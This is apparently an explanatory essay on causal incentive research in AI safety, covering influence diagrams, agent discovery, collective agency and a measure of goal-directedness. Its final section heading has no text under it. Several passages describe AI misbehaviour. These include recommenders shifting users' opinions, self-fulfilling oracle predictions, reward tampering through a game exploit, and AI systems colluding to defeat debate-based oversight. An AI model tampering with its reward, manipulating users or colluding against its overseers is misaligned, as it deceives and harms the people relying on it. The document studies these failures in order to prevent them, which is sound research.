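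The prediction must describe the user as they were before the posts influenced them. A model trained on ordinary browsing histories would also learn how earlier posts changed users' opinions, which would bring the incentive back. The paper suggests training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw only that post.

In the thesis, Carey replaces the predicted clicks with the clicks the user would make after seeing posts that change nobody's opinion. This quantity is counterfactual, and no experiment can measure it without further assumptions. Carey points to work by Micah Carroll and colleagues that offers one workable set of assumptions, under which an analyst infers hidden opinions from gradual changes in a user's behaviour. Such redesigns are examples of path-specific objectives, which leave out chosen effects of an agent's decisions.

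### What changed between 2019 and 2021

The 2019 draft called value of information an "observation incentive" and value of control an "intervention incentive". The 2021 paper keeps the draft's graphical criteria for both. However, the draft misinterpreted the concepts, since its names suggest that both predict what an agent will do.

Carey and colleagues objected in 2020 that these concepts include things the agent can't bring about. Under them, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, and a pilot would have an observation incentive on altitude even with a broken altimeter. The 2019 draft had partly anticipated this objection by avoiding the term "control incentive", because such an incentive should apply only to variables the agent can influence.

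The difference matters in that draft's safety example, a question-answering system rewarded for correct answers. Suppose the system is asked whether a company will go bankrupt. If it answers yes, investors may panic and the company may fail, which would make the answer correct. Because its answers can affect the outcomes that determine its reward, the system has an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions.

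A counterfactual oracle, proposed by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, avoids this by tossing a biased coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is always zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system later gets 1 or −1 depending on whether it was right. An intervention incentive on the world remains on tails, because the system would still gain if it could make its answer come true, so the 2019 draft had to explain separately that the system lacks the means to do so. Instrumental control covers both motive and means, and by its criterion there is no such incentive on the world under either result.

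The 2020 draft introduced response incentives and control incentives. The 2021 paper renamed the latter "instrumental control incentives" and returned to the decision analysts' names for the two older concepts. It also tightened a definition by requiring a single situation in which all optimal policies show the incentive, where the 2020 version had allowed each policy to show it in a different situation.

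The treatment of fairness changed more, and the later version may not be better in every respect. The 2019 draft judged a system by whether it had a reason to infer a sensitive attribute. Its example builds on a 1975 study of the University of California, Berkeley, which found that women had a lower admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. In the example, two universities both consider an applicant's choice of department. One wants the right number of students in each department, while the other covertly tries to skew the balance of men and women. Gender can have value of information only for the second university.

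Response incentives can't distinguish these universities, because at both of them gender affects the choice of department, which affects admission. The grade predictor would pass the 2019 test, even though its decisions can depend on race through the applicant's school. Carey and colleagues suggested combining the tests, so that a system has an unfair incentive only if it fails both. The 2021 paper doesn't use this combined test and ties fairness mainly to response incentives. Which test to use depends on whether unfairness lies in what a system has an incentive to learn or in what influences its decisions.

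### Reward tampering

The group has also applied these tools to reward tampering, in which an agent raises its reward by interfering with the process that produces it. The 2019 draft cites a 2014 demonstration that a player of *Super Mario World* can make the game run arbitrary code by pressing the right sequence of buttons. A learning agent could in principle use such a sequence to give itself a high score without finishing the game.

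If the agent's actions can affect the program that computes its reward, and that program affects later rewards, the diagram contains a path from the decision through the program to the utility. The diagram then permits an instrumental control incentive on the program. The same is true of the observations that feed into the reward and of any human feedback that trains the reward function. Earlier researchers often relied on philosophical arguments or built a separate mathematical model for each of these problems, but diagrams let researchers analyze them all in the same way.

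A designer can cut the path at either end, by securing the reward program so that the agent's actions can't reach it or by changing the agent's objective. Under a scheme called current-RF optimisation, the agent judges possible futures by the reward function it has now. It would gain nothing by rewriting the function, because it wouldn't use the new version to judge those futures. Everitt, Fox and colleagues list this among the methods that remove instrumental control incentives, along with counterfactual oracles. As with the recommender's predicted clicks, the agent may still be able to change the variable, but its objective no longer depends on the result.

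The game also shows why value of control, the older and broader concept, remains useful. Few designers would draw an arrow from a controller's buttons to the code that keeps the score. Without that arrow, the scoring code doesn't meet the instrumental control criterion, but it still has value of control because it affects the reward whether or not the agent can influence it. A designer can therefore use value of control to decide which parts of a system need extra protection in case the diagram is wrong.

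### More than one decision

Most agents of interest make many decisions. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to apply the single-decision results to them. An analyst can treat the agent's whole policy as one decision, but then can't say which action an incentive belongs to. Or the analyst can fix the policy for every decision except one, but then the answer may depend on the policy chosen.

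Carey illustrates the second difficulty with a combination lock that opens on 9, 9. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the second dial if it sets the first to 9, but not if it sets the first to 8, because then the lock stays shut whatever it does with the second. Carey therefore defines four versions of each incentive, according to whether it must hold for all or just some of the agent's policies, and whether only optimal policies count.

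The weakest of the four versions requires the incentive to appear under at least one policy for the other decisions, even a bad one. An analyst can test for this version by treating the other decisions as chance events and applying the single-decision criterion. If this test shows no incentive, all four versions are absent, so the criterion remains sound for any number of decisions.

Completeness is harder to extend, and it depends on what the agent remembers. An agent has perfect recall if, at every decision, it knows all its earlier decisions and everything it knew when it made them. Under a weaker condition, solubility, the agent can forget information that no longer helps it choose well. An analyst can solve a soluble diagram backwards, starting with the last decision.

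*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022), by Chris van Merwijk and colleagues, settles the question for that class. As in the single-decision case, the proof constructs a model for every diagram in which the criterion doesn't rule out that observing a variable X has value. In this model, X is a random bit. The other variables are set up so that a policy is optimal only if the agent reproduces that bit at decision D, which it can't do without observing X.

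Insoluble diagrams remain the open case. In a simple one, two decisions affect the same utility, and the agent can't recall either choice when making the other, though each would be useful to know. Neither decision can therefore be analyzed first. Carey proved with Sanghack Lee and Robin Evans that, for one class of these diagrams, observations that the best existing criterion fails to rule out can be valuable. There was still no complete criterion when the thesis appeared in June 2024.

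This gap is less serious for a designer than it sounds, because when the existing criterion rules out value of information, the result holds for insoluble diagrams too. But nobody has proved that every observation the criterion flags in an insoluble diagram could be valuable. In some of these diagrams, it may flag an observation that would have no value in any model with those arrows.

A second agent complicates the analysis more than a second decision does, because the agent may adapt. If an opponent learns that a player has gained extra information, the opponent may become more cautious, which can leave the player worse off. The definition of value of information compares how well an agent can do with and without an observation. That comparison makes little sense if it holds other agents' behaviour fixed when in reality they would respond.

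This can happen inside a single AI system. In a common design called actor-critic, a critic learns to predict the reward that actions will bring, and an actor chooses actions to get high scores from the critic. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and no path leads from the actor's action through the state of the world to that score. Under the single-decision criterion, the actor therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the state. Yet it behaves as if it had one, because the critic has learned which actions lead to rewarding states. Everitt, Fox and colleagues say the criterion is safe to use only when no other mechanism in the system adapts to the change being considered. To check that condition, an analyst has to know which parts of the system adapt, and therefore where its agents are.

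## The case for finding agents by experiment

The group's second main claim is that experiments can reveal which parts of a system are agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. To test for agency, an experimenter changes how the world responds to a system's actions, gives the system a chance to learn of the change, and checks whether its policy changes too. Incentive analysis needs a test like this because the person drawing a diagram often assumes which nodes are decisions, and a wrong assumption can make an unsafe design look safe.

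### A rock in a pipe

Kenton and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that reasons move agents to act. A firm charges a certain price because it expects that price to bring in the most profit. If the firm learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably charge something else. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as any plug, but it would stay the same size in a wider pipe, so by this definition it isn't an agent.

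Under Dennett's "intentional stance", something is an agent if it is useful to understand its behaviour as an attempt to achieve an objective. Kenton and colleagues say their definition either replaces Dennett's or makes it explicit, depending on how one reads him. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues offered a formal version of Dennett's idea, in which a system is an agent if stating its objective gives a shorter description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice already has a description too short to compress, and that the rock may count as an agent because compression depends only on what a system actually does.

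Two other definitions come from online essays. In 2020 Alex Flint defined an optimising system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target states. Kenton and colleagues object that this doesn't identify which part of the system is the agent and which part is its environment. Scott Garrabrant's 2021 proposal is much closer to their own definition. It treats agents as ways for the future to influence the past through the agent's model of the future. Similarly, the group's diagrams have arrows pointing from the rules that govern later events back to the rule that governs the decision.

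The new definition is harder to apply because it requires more than watching a system. Someone has to change the system's environment, or at least work out what would happen if they did.

### A mouse on ice

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The CID is the chain choice → position → cheese.

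If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese either by arriving on the right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left, with a total probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Choosing left gives 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, so the mouse should choose right. If q drops to 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will choose left. In general, the probability for right minus the probability for left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the best choice reverses when only one of p and q crosses one half and stays the same when both do.

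A mechanised causal graph adds nodes for p, q and the mouse's policy, which an ordinary CID lacks. These nodes are mechanism variables, one for each ordinary, or object-level, variable, and each has an arrow to its own object-level variable. The mechanism for position is the iciness p, the mechanism for the cheese is its distribution q, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy. Arrows also run from iciness and cheese distribution to policy, because the mouse adapts to both. No arrows run the other way, since the ice doesn't adapt to the mouse. Unlike object-level arrows, arrows between mechanisms can form a loop, as when two players adapt to each other.

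These arrows mean little unless someone can measure and change a mechanism. Kenton and colleagues suggest putting the mouse in the grid repeatedly and letting it learn only from earlier trials. The experimenter intervenes on the cheese's mechanism by changing q across all trials, and measures the mouse's policy by recording what it does over many trials once its learning has settled. Moving the cheese in only one later trial is an object-level intervention, which comes too late for the mouse to adapt to.

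### What the mouse wants for its own sake

The mouse adapts to both the iciness and the cheese distribution, but it wants only the cheese. To tell a goal from a means, the experimenter cuts variables off from those downstream of them. The experimenter does this with a structural mechanism intervention, which changes a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level parents. For example, the experimenter could give the mouse cheese on a random half of trials, so that the mouse's position has no effect on whether it gets cheese.

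An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is called terminal if it passes two tests:

1. After the experimenter has cut W off from its children, the mechanism of V still responds to the mechanism of W in at least one set-up.
2. After the experimenter has cut V off from its children, the mechanism of V never responds to the mechanism of W.

The first test asks whether W matters for its own sake, and the second whether V adapts because of its effects.

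The arrow from cheese distribution to policy passes both tests. In the first, the cheese node has no children to cut off, so the mouse still responds to q. In the second, the experimenter sets the mouse's position at random, regardless of its choice. Its choice no longer affects its chance of getting cheese, so it has no reason to change its policy when q changes.

The arrow from iciness to policy fails the first test, because when the mouse gets cheese at random regardless of its position, it has no reason to care how slippery the floor is. The mouse therefore values its position only as a means to cheese.

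These cuts are interventions on mechanisms because the mouse has to be able to learn about them. If it didn't know that its position had stopped mattering, it would keep adapting to the ice, and its position would look like a goal.

### From experiments to a diagram

Algorithm 1 turns experimental results into a mechanised causal graph with its terminal arrows marked. It begins with a procedure called leave-one-out discovery. To test for an arrow from W to V, the experimenter holds every other variable fixed, sets W to one value and then another, and compares the distributions of V. If they differ for any setting of the other variables, there is an arrow. Because everything else is fixed, only a direct effect can show up, and the procedure works even when the arrows form loops. The whole algorithm has four steps:

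1. Run leave-one-out discovery on all the variables, both object-level and mechanism.
2. Sort the arrows into those between object-level variables, those between mechanisms, and those from a mechanism to its own variable. If an arrow fits none of these, or a variable lacks exactly one mechanism, stop and report an error.
3. For each arrow between mechanisms, apply the first test and mark the arrow as terminal if it passes.
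4. Apply the second test to the marked arrows and remove the mark from any that fail.

The mouse example has six variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs to test. Seven of them have arrows, and only the arrow from cheese distribution to policy is terminal.

Algorithm 2 converts this result into a game graph, which is a CID that can include several agents. If a terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, the algorithm labels V a decision and W a utility. All other variables become chance nodes. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows, directly or through other decisions and utilities, get the same colour, which shows that they belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, the choice becomes a decision, the cheese a utility and the position a chance node, as in the original diagram.

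A third algorithm converts a game graph back into a mechanised causal graph. It uses a d-separation test that Daphne Koller and Brian Milch published in 2003 to work out which mechanisms could affect the best policy for a decision. Converting a mechanised graph to a game graph and back doesn't always return the original, because a mechanised graph can contain arrows that a game graph can't represent.

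### Five assumptions

Kenton and colleagues prove that if a system satisfies five assumptions, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 recovers its true game graph. They give examples of what happens when the first assumption fails, and their proof shows where the other four are needed.

1. Each agent must be separable from the others. In a graph of decisions and the utilities they affect, every connected piece must be exactly one agent, with at least one decision and one utility. Without this, the algorithms can merge agents or miss them.
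2. Agents must choose the best available policy in every situation and after every mechanism intervention, given what the other agents do. A mouse that keeps going right out of habit after the cheese moves will look no different from the rock.
3. Agents must break ties in a fixed way. When the mouse's choice has no effect, all its policies are equally good. If it switched between them on a whim whenever q changed, the arrow from cheese distribution to policy would fail the second test, and the algorithms would miss the mouse.
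4. Only decisions may have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows. If some other variable had one, Algorithm 2 would wrongly label it a decision.
5. The experimenter must be able to give each variable any deterministic dependence on its parents. Suppose q can be varied only between 0.6 and 0.9. It never crosses one half, so the mouse never reacts to it, and the algorithms find no agent.

The paper gives two examples that break the first assumption. One is an assistance game, in which a robot helps a human whose preferences it can't observe directly, and both have the same utility. Algorithm 1 produces the correct mechanised graph, but Algorithm 2 then assigns every decision to a single agent.

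In the other example, an agent can affect its own utility only through the way a second agent adapts. A parent decides how many gold stars a child earns for tidying a room. The child cares only about the stars, and the parent cares only about how tidy the room is. If the child's policy is held fixed, changing the number of stars doesn't affect the room's tidiness, so Algorithm 2 labels the parent's decision and utility as chance nodes.

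The proof builds a case in which each decision matters, using the same chain of copied values as the completeness proof for instrumental control. The experimenter then inverts the last step of the chain, and the agent switches its choice from 1 to 0. This reveals an arrow from the utility's mechanism to the agent's policy that passes both tests. A variable that isn't a utility can't affect the agent's score once the experimenter cuts it off from its children, so the agent has no reason to respond to it.

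The fourth assumption nearly restates the method's definition of agency, which is responding to something for the sake of one's effects. The theorem shows that the algorithms can recover a game from data that the game produced, but not that such a game describes a real animal or program well. Finding agents requires weaker assumptions than recovering the whole graph correctly. Kenton and colleagues say that Algorithm 2 will detect a decision if the model includes something the agent cares about enough to shape its behaviour, and if the agent can respond to interventions that change its best policy. Under these weaker assumptions, however, the algorithm may also report decisions where there are none.

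### Thermostats, frozen policies and reflexes

The definition has some awkward consequences. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

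The same goes for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Training would produce a different policy in a different environment, so a system that includes the training process is an agent, but the trained policy generally isn't one once it is frozen. Kenton and colleagues accept that this may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

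This leaves a gap for safety work, because the frozen policy is often what people use. A policy that pursued a harmful goal in a fixed way could do a lot of damage without being an agent under the definition. The group itself didn't always apply this definition strictly. Its June 2023 post *Agency from a causal perspective* lists reinforcement learning policies among agents, along with bacteria, football teams and governments.

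Carey pressed the point by asking whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, in a comment on *Discovering Agents*, the forum post by zac_kenton (2022) that announced the paper. Everitt replied that the reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as the thermostat reflects one by its designers. He also suggested a narrower category of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, while an ant probably would not qualify.

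Language models are harder to classify because the definition doesn't settle what counts as their policy. A model with frozen weights can read that a game's controls are reversed and change its plan. If its policy is the whole fixed function from text to text, the policy never adapts and the model isn't an agent. If its policy is the plan it settles on for the task at hand, the policy does adapt, with reading and reasoning doing what training does for simpler systems.

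### Correcting the group's own diagrams

Kenton and colleagues also apply the method to diagrams from the group's earlier papers. The most important case is the content recommender whose utility comes from predicted clicks. Whether this redesign removes the incentive to influence users' opinions depends on how the click predictor was trained, as discussed in the last section.

The new paper adds that the CID looks the same either way. If the predictor learned from ordinary browsing histories, a change in how posts influence people would change the predictor, and therefore the recommender's policy. The mechanised graph shows this as a path from the mechanism for influenced opinions, through the mechanism for predicted clicks, to the policy, but the CID cannot represent the first arrow on that path.

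Kenton and colleagues admit that this "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis", the method behind the group's first claim. They conclude that the method can be trusted only when agents' policies are the only mechanisms that respond to other mechanisms. Many systems may meet this condition, but an analyst can't tell from the CID whether a particular system does.

A second correction is to a diagram in a 2021 paper by Langlois and Everitt about agents whose actions a human can override. The diagram treated the agent's policy as an ordinary variable, with an arrow from the override to the policy, which could suggest that the agent sees each override before it acts. In the mechanised graph, the arrow runs from the mechanism for overrides to the policy, so the agent adapts to how people tend to override it without seeing what they will do this time.

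The method also gives the right answer when there are no agents. In a simple chain of causes with no adapting mechanisms, it finds no arrows between mechanisms and returns an ordinary causal graph.

The research also matters outside AI safety, because researchers who use causality in machine learning commonly assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one does not change the others. The assumption works well for physical laws, such as the one relating temperature to altitude, which is the same in every country. It fails for an agent's policy, which changes when the mechanisms that matter to the agent change. Kenton and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the assumption for data that agents helped to produce, and give sociological data and records of reinforcement learners in training as likely examples.

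### Choosing the variables

The algorithms need a starting list of variables, and the labels they assign depend on it. An appendix to the paper gives an example with three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the algorithms label the blueprint a decision and correctness the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out correctness instead, the blueprint is still the decision, but the thermometer becomes the utility.

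Kenton and colleagues don't see these answers as contradictory, because each is reasonable for the question its modeller is asking. Kenton added on the forum that the coarseness of a model's variables affects the number of agents and the labels, but probably not whether the model contains any agency at all. Kenton had no results to support this. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the paper in 2023. Its abstract, as reprinted in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), says that the algorithm works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions", a qualification that was not in the 2022 abstract.

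The main objection from Carey, the group's co-founder, concerned the division into object-level variables and mechanisms. Carey wrote that checking for agents is easy once someone has made that division, but a physical system doesn't come with one. Carey doubted that there is an objectively right way to make it and thought the definition served mainly to "crystallise how hard it is to identify agents".

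Everitt agreed that the method relies on the division, but pointed to another appendix that derives one from repeated play. Its example is a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. The program's policy in the second round depends on its choice and reward in the first. If the modeller removes the first round's choice and reward from the graph, and then merges the two rounds' mechanisms, the resulting graph has an arrow from the reward's mechanism to the policy. That is a good answer for systems that face the same situation many times, but it doesn't help much with a one-off decision.

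Roman Leventov made a different objection in a comment on *Discovering Agents*. The mouse learns about the ice by slipping on it, so Leventov thought the arrow should run from the mouse's position to a mechanism stored in its brain. He wrote that a mechanism would be "a product of the modeller's imagination" if nobody could change it and it could be observed only through its object-level variable. The repeated-play appendix partly addresses this, because the arrow from iciness to policy includes the trials in which the mouse learns.

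Leventov also argued that people can change their policy in response to a single event, and that others expect them to. This is the more serious problem, because the method assumes that policies stay fixed within a trial and that learning is over before anyone measures the policies. Ånestrand's master's thesis, *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (2024), which Everitt and Fox helped supervise, studied the neglected period when goal-directed behaviour is still emerging.

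Another reader asked how much computation the method needs. Kenton guessed that it grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow that way, but leave-one-out discovery may also have to try every setting of the other variables. With 20 binary variables there are 380 ordered pairs, and each could require testing up to 262,144 settings of the other 18. According to the paper, faster methods exist, but they usually require further assumptions.

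Everitt replied that practical algorithms were "almost irrelevant" because the work was mainly meant to clarify concepts. When a reader pointed out that the paper repeatedly mentions experiments and empirical data, Everitt conceded that "almost irrelevant" was too strong. Everitt wrote that it matters that someone could run the experiment in principle, but that the value doesn't lie in "a magical algorithm that lists all the agents in your environment". The paper fits this view, since Kenton and colleagues reason through all their examples by hand and don't run the algorithms on data from a real system.

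### The actor-critic puzzle

The actor-critic design from the last section has troubled the group for years. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano privately questioned the reliability of incentive analysis because of it. In one apparently reasonable diagram, the critic is the only agent, its utility is the accuracy of its predictions, and the actor's action is a chance event. No path from the critic's prediction to its accuracy runs through the state of the world or the reward, so under the criterion there is no instrumental control incentive on either, even though the system as a whole plainly tries to influence both.

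To see how the algorithms handle this, suppose, with invented numbers, that action 1 leads to a good state with probability 0.8 and action 0 with probability 0.2. The good state brings a reward with probability 0.9 and the bad state with probability 0.1. An accurate critic predicts 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for action 1 and 0.26 for action 0, so the actor chooses action 1.

If the two actions' effects on the state are swapped but the critic's predictions are held fixed, the actor still chooses action 1, so there is no arrow from the state's mechanism to the actor's policy. If the critic is free to adapt, its predictions swap and the actor switches to action 0. The state's mechanism therefore affects the actor only through the critic.

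The algorithms find two agents here, an actor that aims for a high score from the critic and a critic that aims to be accurate. Christiano's single-agent diagram was wrong, and the single-agent criterion doesn't apply to the correct one. Kenton and colleagues also drew a coarser diagram with only the action, the state and the reward. In it, a single agent has an instrumental control incentive on the state, as expected. They called this diagram accurate too, but they didn't explain when two agents can legitimately be merged into one.

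### When a group counts as one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) offered an explanation four years later in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. Hammond was listed as a member on the group's 2023 slide, and the other two are at the University of Copenhagen. They studied this because they worry that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has. They treat a group as one agent when a simpler causal model, in which the group is a single rational agent, correctly predicts what the group does.

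They first define an individual agent. A variable's mechanism is an agent with respect to a utility function and a notion of rationality if its policy is one that a rational agent with that utility function could choose, however the other mechanisms are set. "Rational" usually means playing a best response, a policy that maximises expected utility given everything else.

On this definition alone, everything is an agent, because any behaviour maximises a constant utility. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour, given the same inputs, differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes a rock but not a variable that changes for no purpose, since with constant utility those changes also count as best responses.

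The second definition specifies when a simple, high-level model is faithful to a detailed, low-level one. Each variable in the simple model corresponds to one or more variables in the detailed model. One set of functions translates low-level values into high-level values, and another does the same for interventions. The simple model is a mechanised abstraction of the detailed one if intervening in the detailed model and then translating the outcome always gives the same result as translating the intervention and then making it in the simple model. The abstraction is strong if every intervention in the simple model corresponds to at least one in the detailed model.

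Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the coarse actor-critic diagram is a strong abstraction of the detailed one, and that its single agent maximises reward. With the numbers above, this agent compares 0.74 with 0.26 and picks action 1. After the swap it picks action 0, just as the actor and critic do together. Its choice matches theirs however the actions affect the state and the state affects the reward. This solves Christiano's puzzle, because the actor and critic together behave exactly like an agent that maximises reward, although neither does so alone.

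Another result shows that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if the simple model is a strong abstraction that keeps all the distinctions among the group's inputs, and if none of the group's members ever changes its rule in response to other mechanisms.

The condition about inputs prevents false alarms. For example, a device might always turn left on ice and right on snow, while a simple model records both as "cold". If snow becomes more common, the device will turn right more often when it is "cold", and it will seem to have adapted even though its rule hasn't changed.

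The authors hope that results like this could support safety schemes in which AI systems check each other, such as debates between two models, which would fail if the systems colluded. But this result covers only groups whose members don't adapt, and most of the systems that people worry about can adapt.

Even a shared goal doesn't guarantee a collective agent. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and each gets a utility of 2 if both choose 1, a utility of 1 if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two agents that only play best responses can get stuck choosing 0, because neither gains by switching alone, so they aren't a collective agent under this notion of rationality. They become one if each chooses assuming the other will respond sensibly. Algorithm 2, by contrast, would assign both decisions to one agent because the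 utility is shared.

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested how well the idea works as an approximation. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is the country's pollution, Q is the world's total, and a, b and d vary from person to person. They reduced citizens' taste for pollution, a, by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They then trained a neural network to convert these changes into changes in the utility function of a single agent for each country. If countries behave like agents, this model should predict how much they pollute.

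They tried three voting rules. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the pollution level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the median vote wins. Under the random dictator rule, one citizen drawn at random decides for the country. The baseline always predicts that pollution levels stay as they were before any change in preferences. The table gives the average absolute error, summed over the five countries.

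| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result was largely guaranteed, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as the utility function the model assumes for a country. The countries are therefore exact collective agents, and the remaining error comes from the network's training. Median voting is the more informative test, because the set-up did not ensure that a country's median vote would follow any single utility function of that form.

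In any one draw, each country acts exactly like an agent with its dictator's preferences, so the random dictator result is not evidence against these countries being agents. The model fails because the network's input includes how every citizen's preferences changed but not which citizen will decide.

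## The case for measuring goal-directedness by degree

The group's third main claim is that goal-directedness comes in degrees that researchers can measure. The adaptation test from the last section gives only a yes or a no, so a mouse that changes course whenever the cheese moves gets the same result as one that barely alters its habits. A numerical score could distinguish the two, and it could show whether newer AI systems pursue goals more strongly than older ones.

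### Why members wanted a number

The group described agency as a matter of degree before it had a way to measure that degree. In the group's 2023 post on agency, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues listed eight dimensions along which agents differ, including how many options a system has and how consistently it pursues one goal over time. A system can be high on one dimension and low on another. For example, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is more consistent than any human but has far fewer options. They left measuring goal-directedness in language models and in people to future work.

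In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) then proposed a single score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Two of the four authors, MacDermott and Everitt, had also worked on the adaptation test, and they explained in an appendix what they now thought was wrong with it.

Their first complaint is close to Carey's. A modeller can draw the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent in only one of the drawings, although the causal structure is the same. Their second is that the test assumes the agent's utility is among the variables, whereas for Dennett a goal is something an observer attributes to a system. Finally, the earlier algorithms were theoretical, and the authors wanted something they could run.

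They admit that the new approach has a drawback: unlike the adaptation test, MEG examines behaviour under only one set of conditions.

### How the score works

MEG is the improvement over chance that an observer gains by predicting a system's behaviour on the supposition that it is maximising a given utility. The supposition has to allow for mistakes, because a clumsy agent can have a goal too. The calculation has four steps:

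1. Choose a utility, and list every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve.
2. For each level, find the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in all other respects. This is the maximum entropy policy, and it assumes nothing about the system beyond a goal and a level of skill.
3. Use each of these policies to predict the system's actual decisions, and keep the one that predicts best.
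4. Subtract the accuracy of a blind guess that treats all options as equally likely.

In symbols, the score of a policy π for a utility U is

MEG_U(π) = max_q E_π[ Σ_D ( log q(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

Here q ranges over the maximum entropy policies, the sum runs over the system's decisions D, Pa_D is what the system observes before each decision, and |D| is the number of options. E_π is the average when the system follows π. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. One bit, the information in a fair coin toss, is 0.69 nats.

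For a single decision d made after observing s, the maximum entropy policies all have the form

q(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

β is called the rationality parameter. The policy is random at β = 0 and picks the best option more reliably as β grows.

The paper's example is simpler than the mouse on ice. A mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right, which are equally likely, and moves towards it or away from it. Utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The model policy goes towards it with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β is log 2, or about 0.69. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A blind guess gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

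| Chance that the mouse goes towards the cheese | Best-fitting β | Average log probability | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | ∞ | 0 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0% | −∞ | 0 | 0.69 |

The first two scores match the paper's, and the zero for a random mouse follows from one of its propositions. (The paper labels the best-fitting policy for the 80% mouse with an expected utility of 0.8. That is its chance of success, and its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The slip doesn't affect the score.)

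The score can be read as evidence of goal-seeking. If the mouse goes towards the cheese in eight out of ten trials, the best-fitting goal-seeking policy makes that record about seven times as probable as random movement does. If the mouse goes towards the cheese all ten times, the ratio is 1,024.

In the bottom two rows of the table, a mouse that always avoids cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because avoiding the cheese every time is no more likely to be an accident than finding it every time. They note that policies that do worse than random could be given negative scores, but they leave out the minus sign for simplicity.

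### What the authors proved

Multiplying a utility by a constant, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the MEG score. This matters because the units of utility are arbitrary. An older method, from research on inferring goals from behaviour, in effect fixes β at 1, so its results depend on those units. For the mouse that always finds the cheese, doubling the utility raises the average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018, as if the mouse had become more goal-directed. For the 80% mouse, doubling lowers it from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than a blind guess. MEG avoids the problem because β halves when the utility doubles.

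The score ranges from 0 to the sum of log |D| over all the decisions. A random policy scores 0, and a policy that is uniquely best or uniquely worst reaches the maximum. The maximum is 0.69 for one choice between two options and 6.9 for ten such choices, so larger problems allow larger scores.

A system also scores 0 for any utility it can't affect. All its policies then have the same expected utility, so the most random way to achieve that utility is to choose uniformly at random. The best prediction is therefore the same as the blind guess, and the difference in accuracy between them is 0.

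The last result applies when a set of variables S d-separates a system's decisions from a later target T, so that the decisions are linked to T only through S. The system then scores at least as high for S as for T, provided the observer may choose the best-fitting utility in each case. An observer therefore needn't wait for distant results. If a system is steering towards an outcome next week and can influence it only through tomorrow's state of the world, its behaviour will look at least as goal-directed with respect to tomorrow's state.

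### When nobody knows the goal

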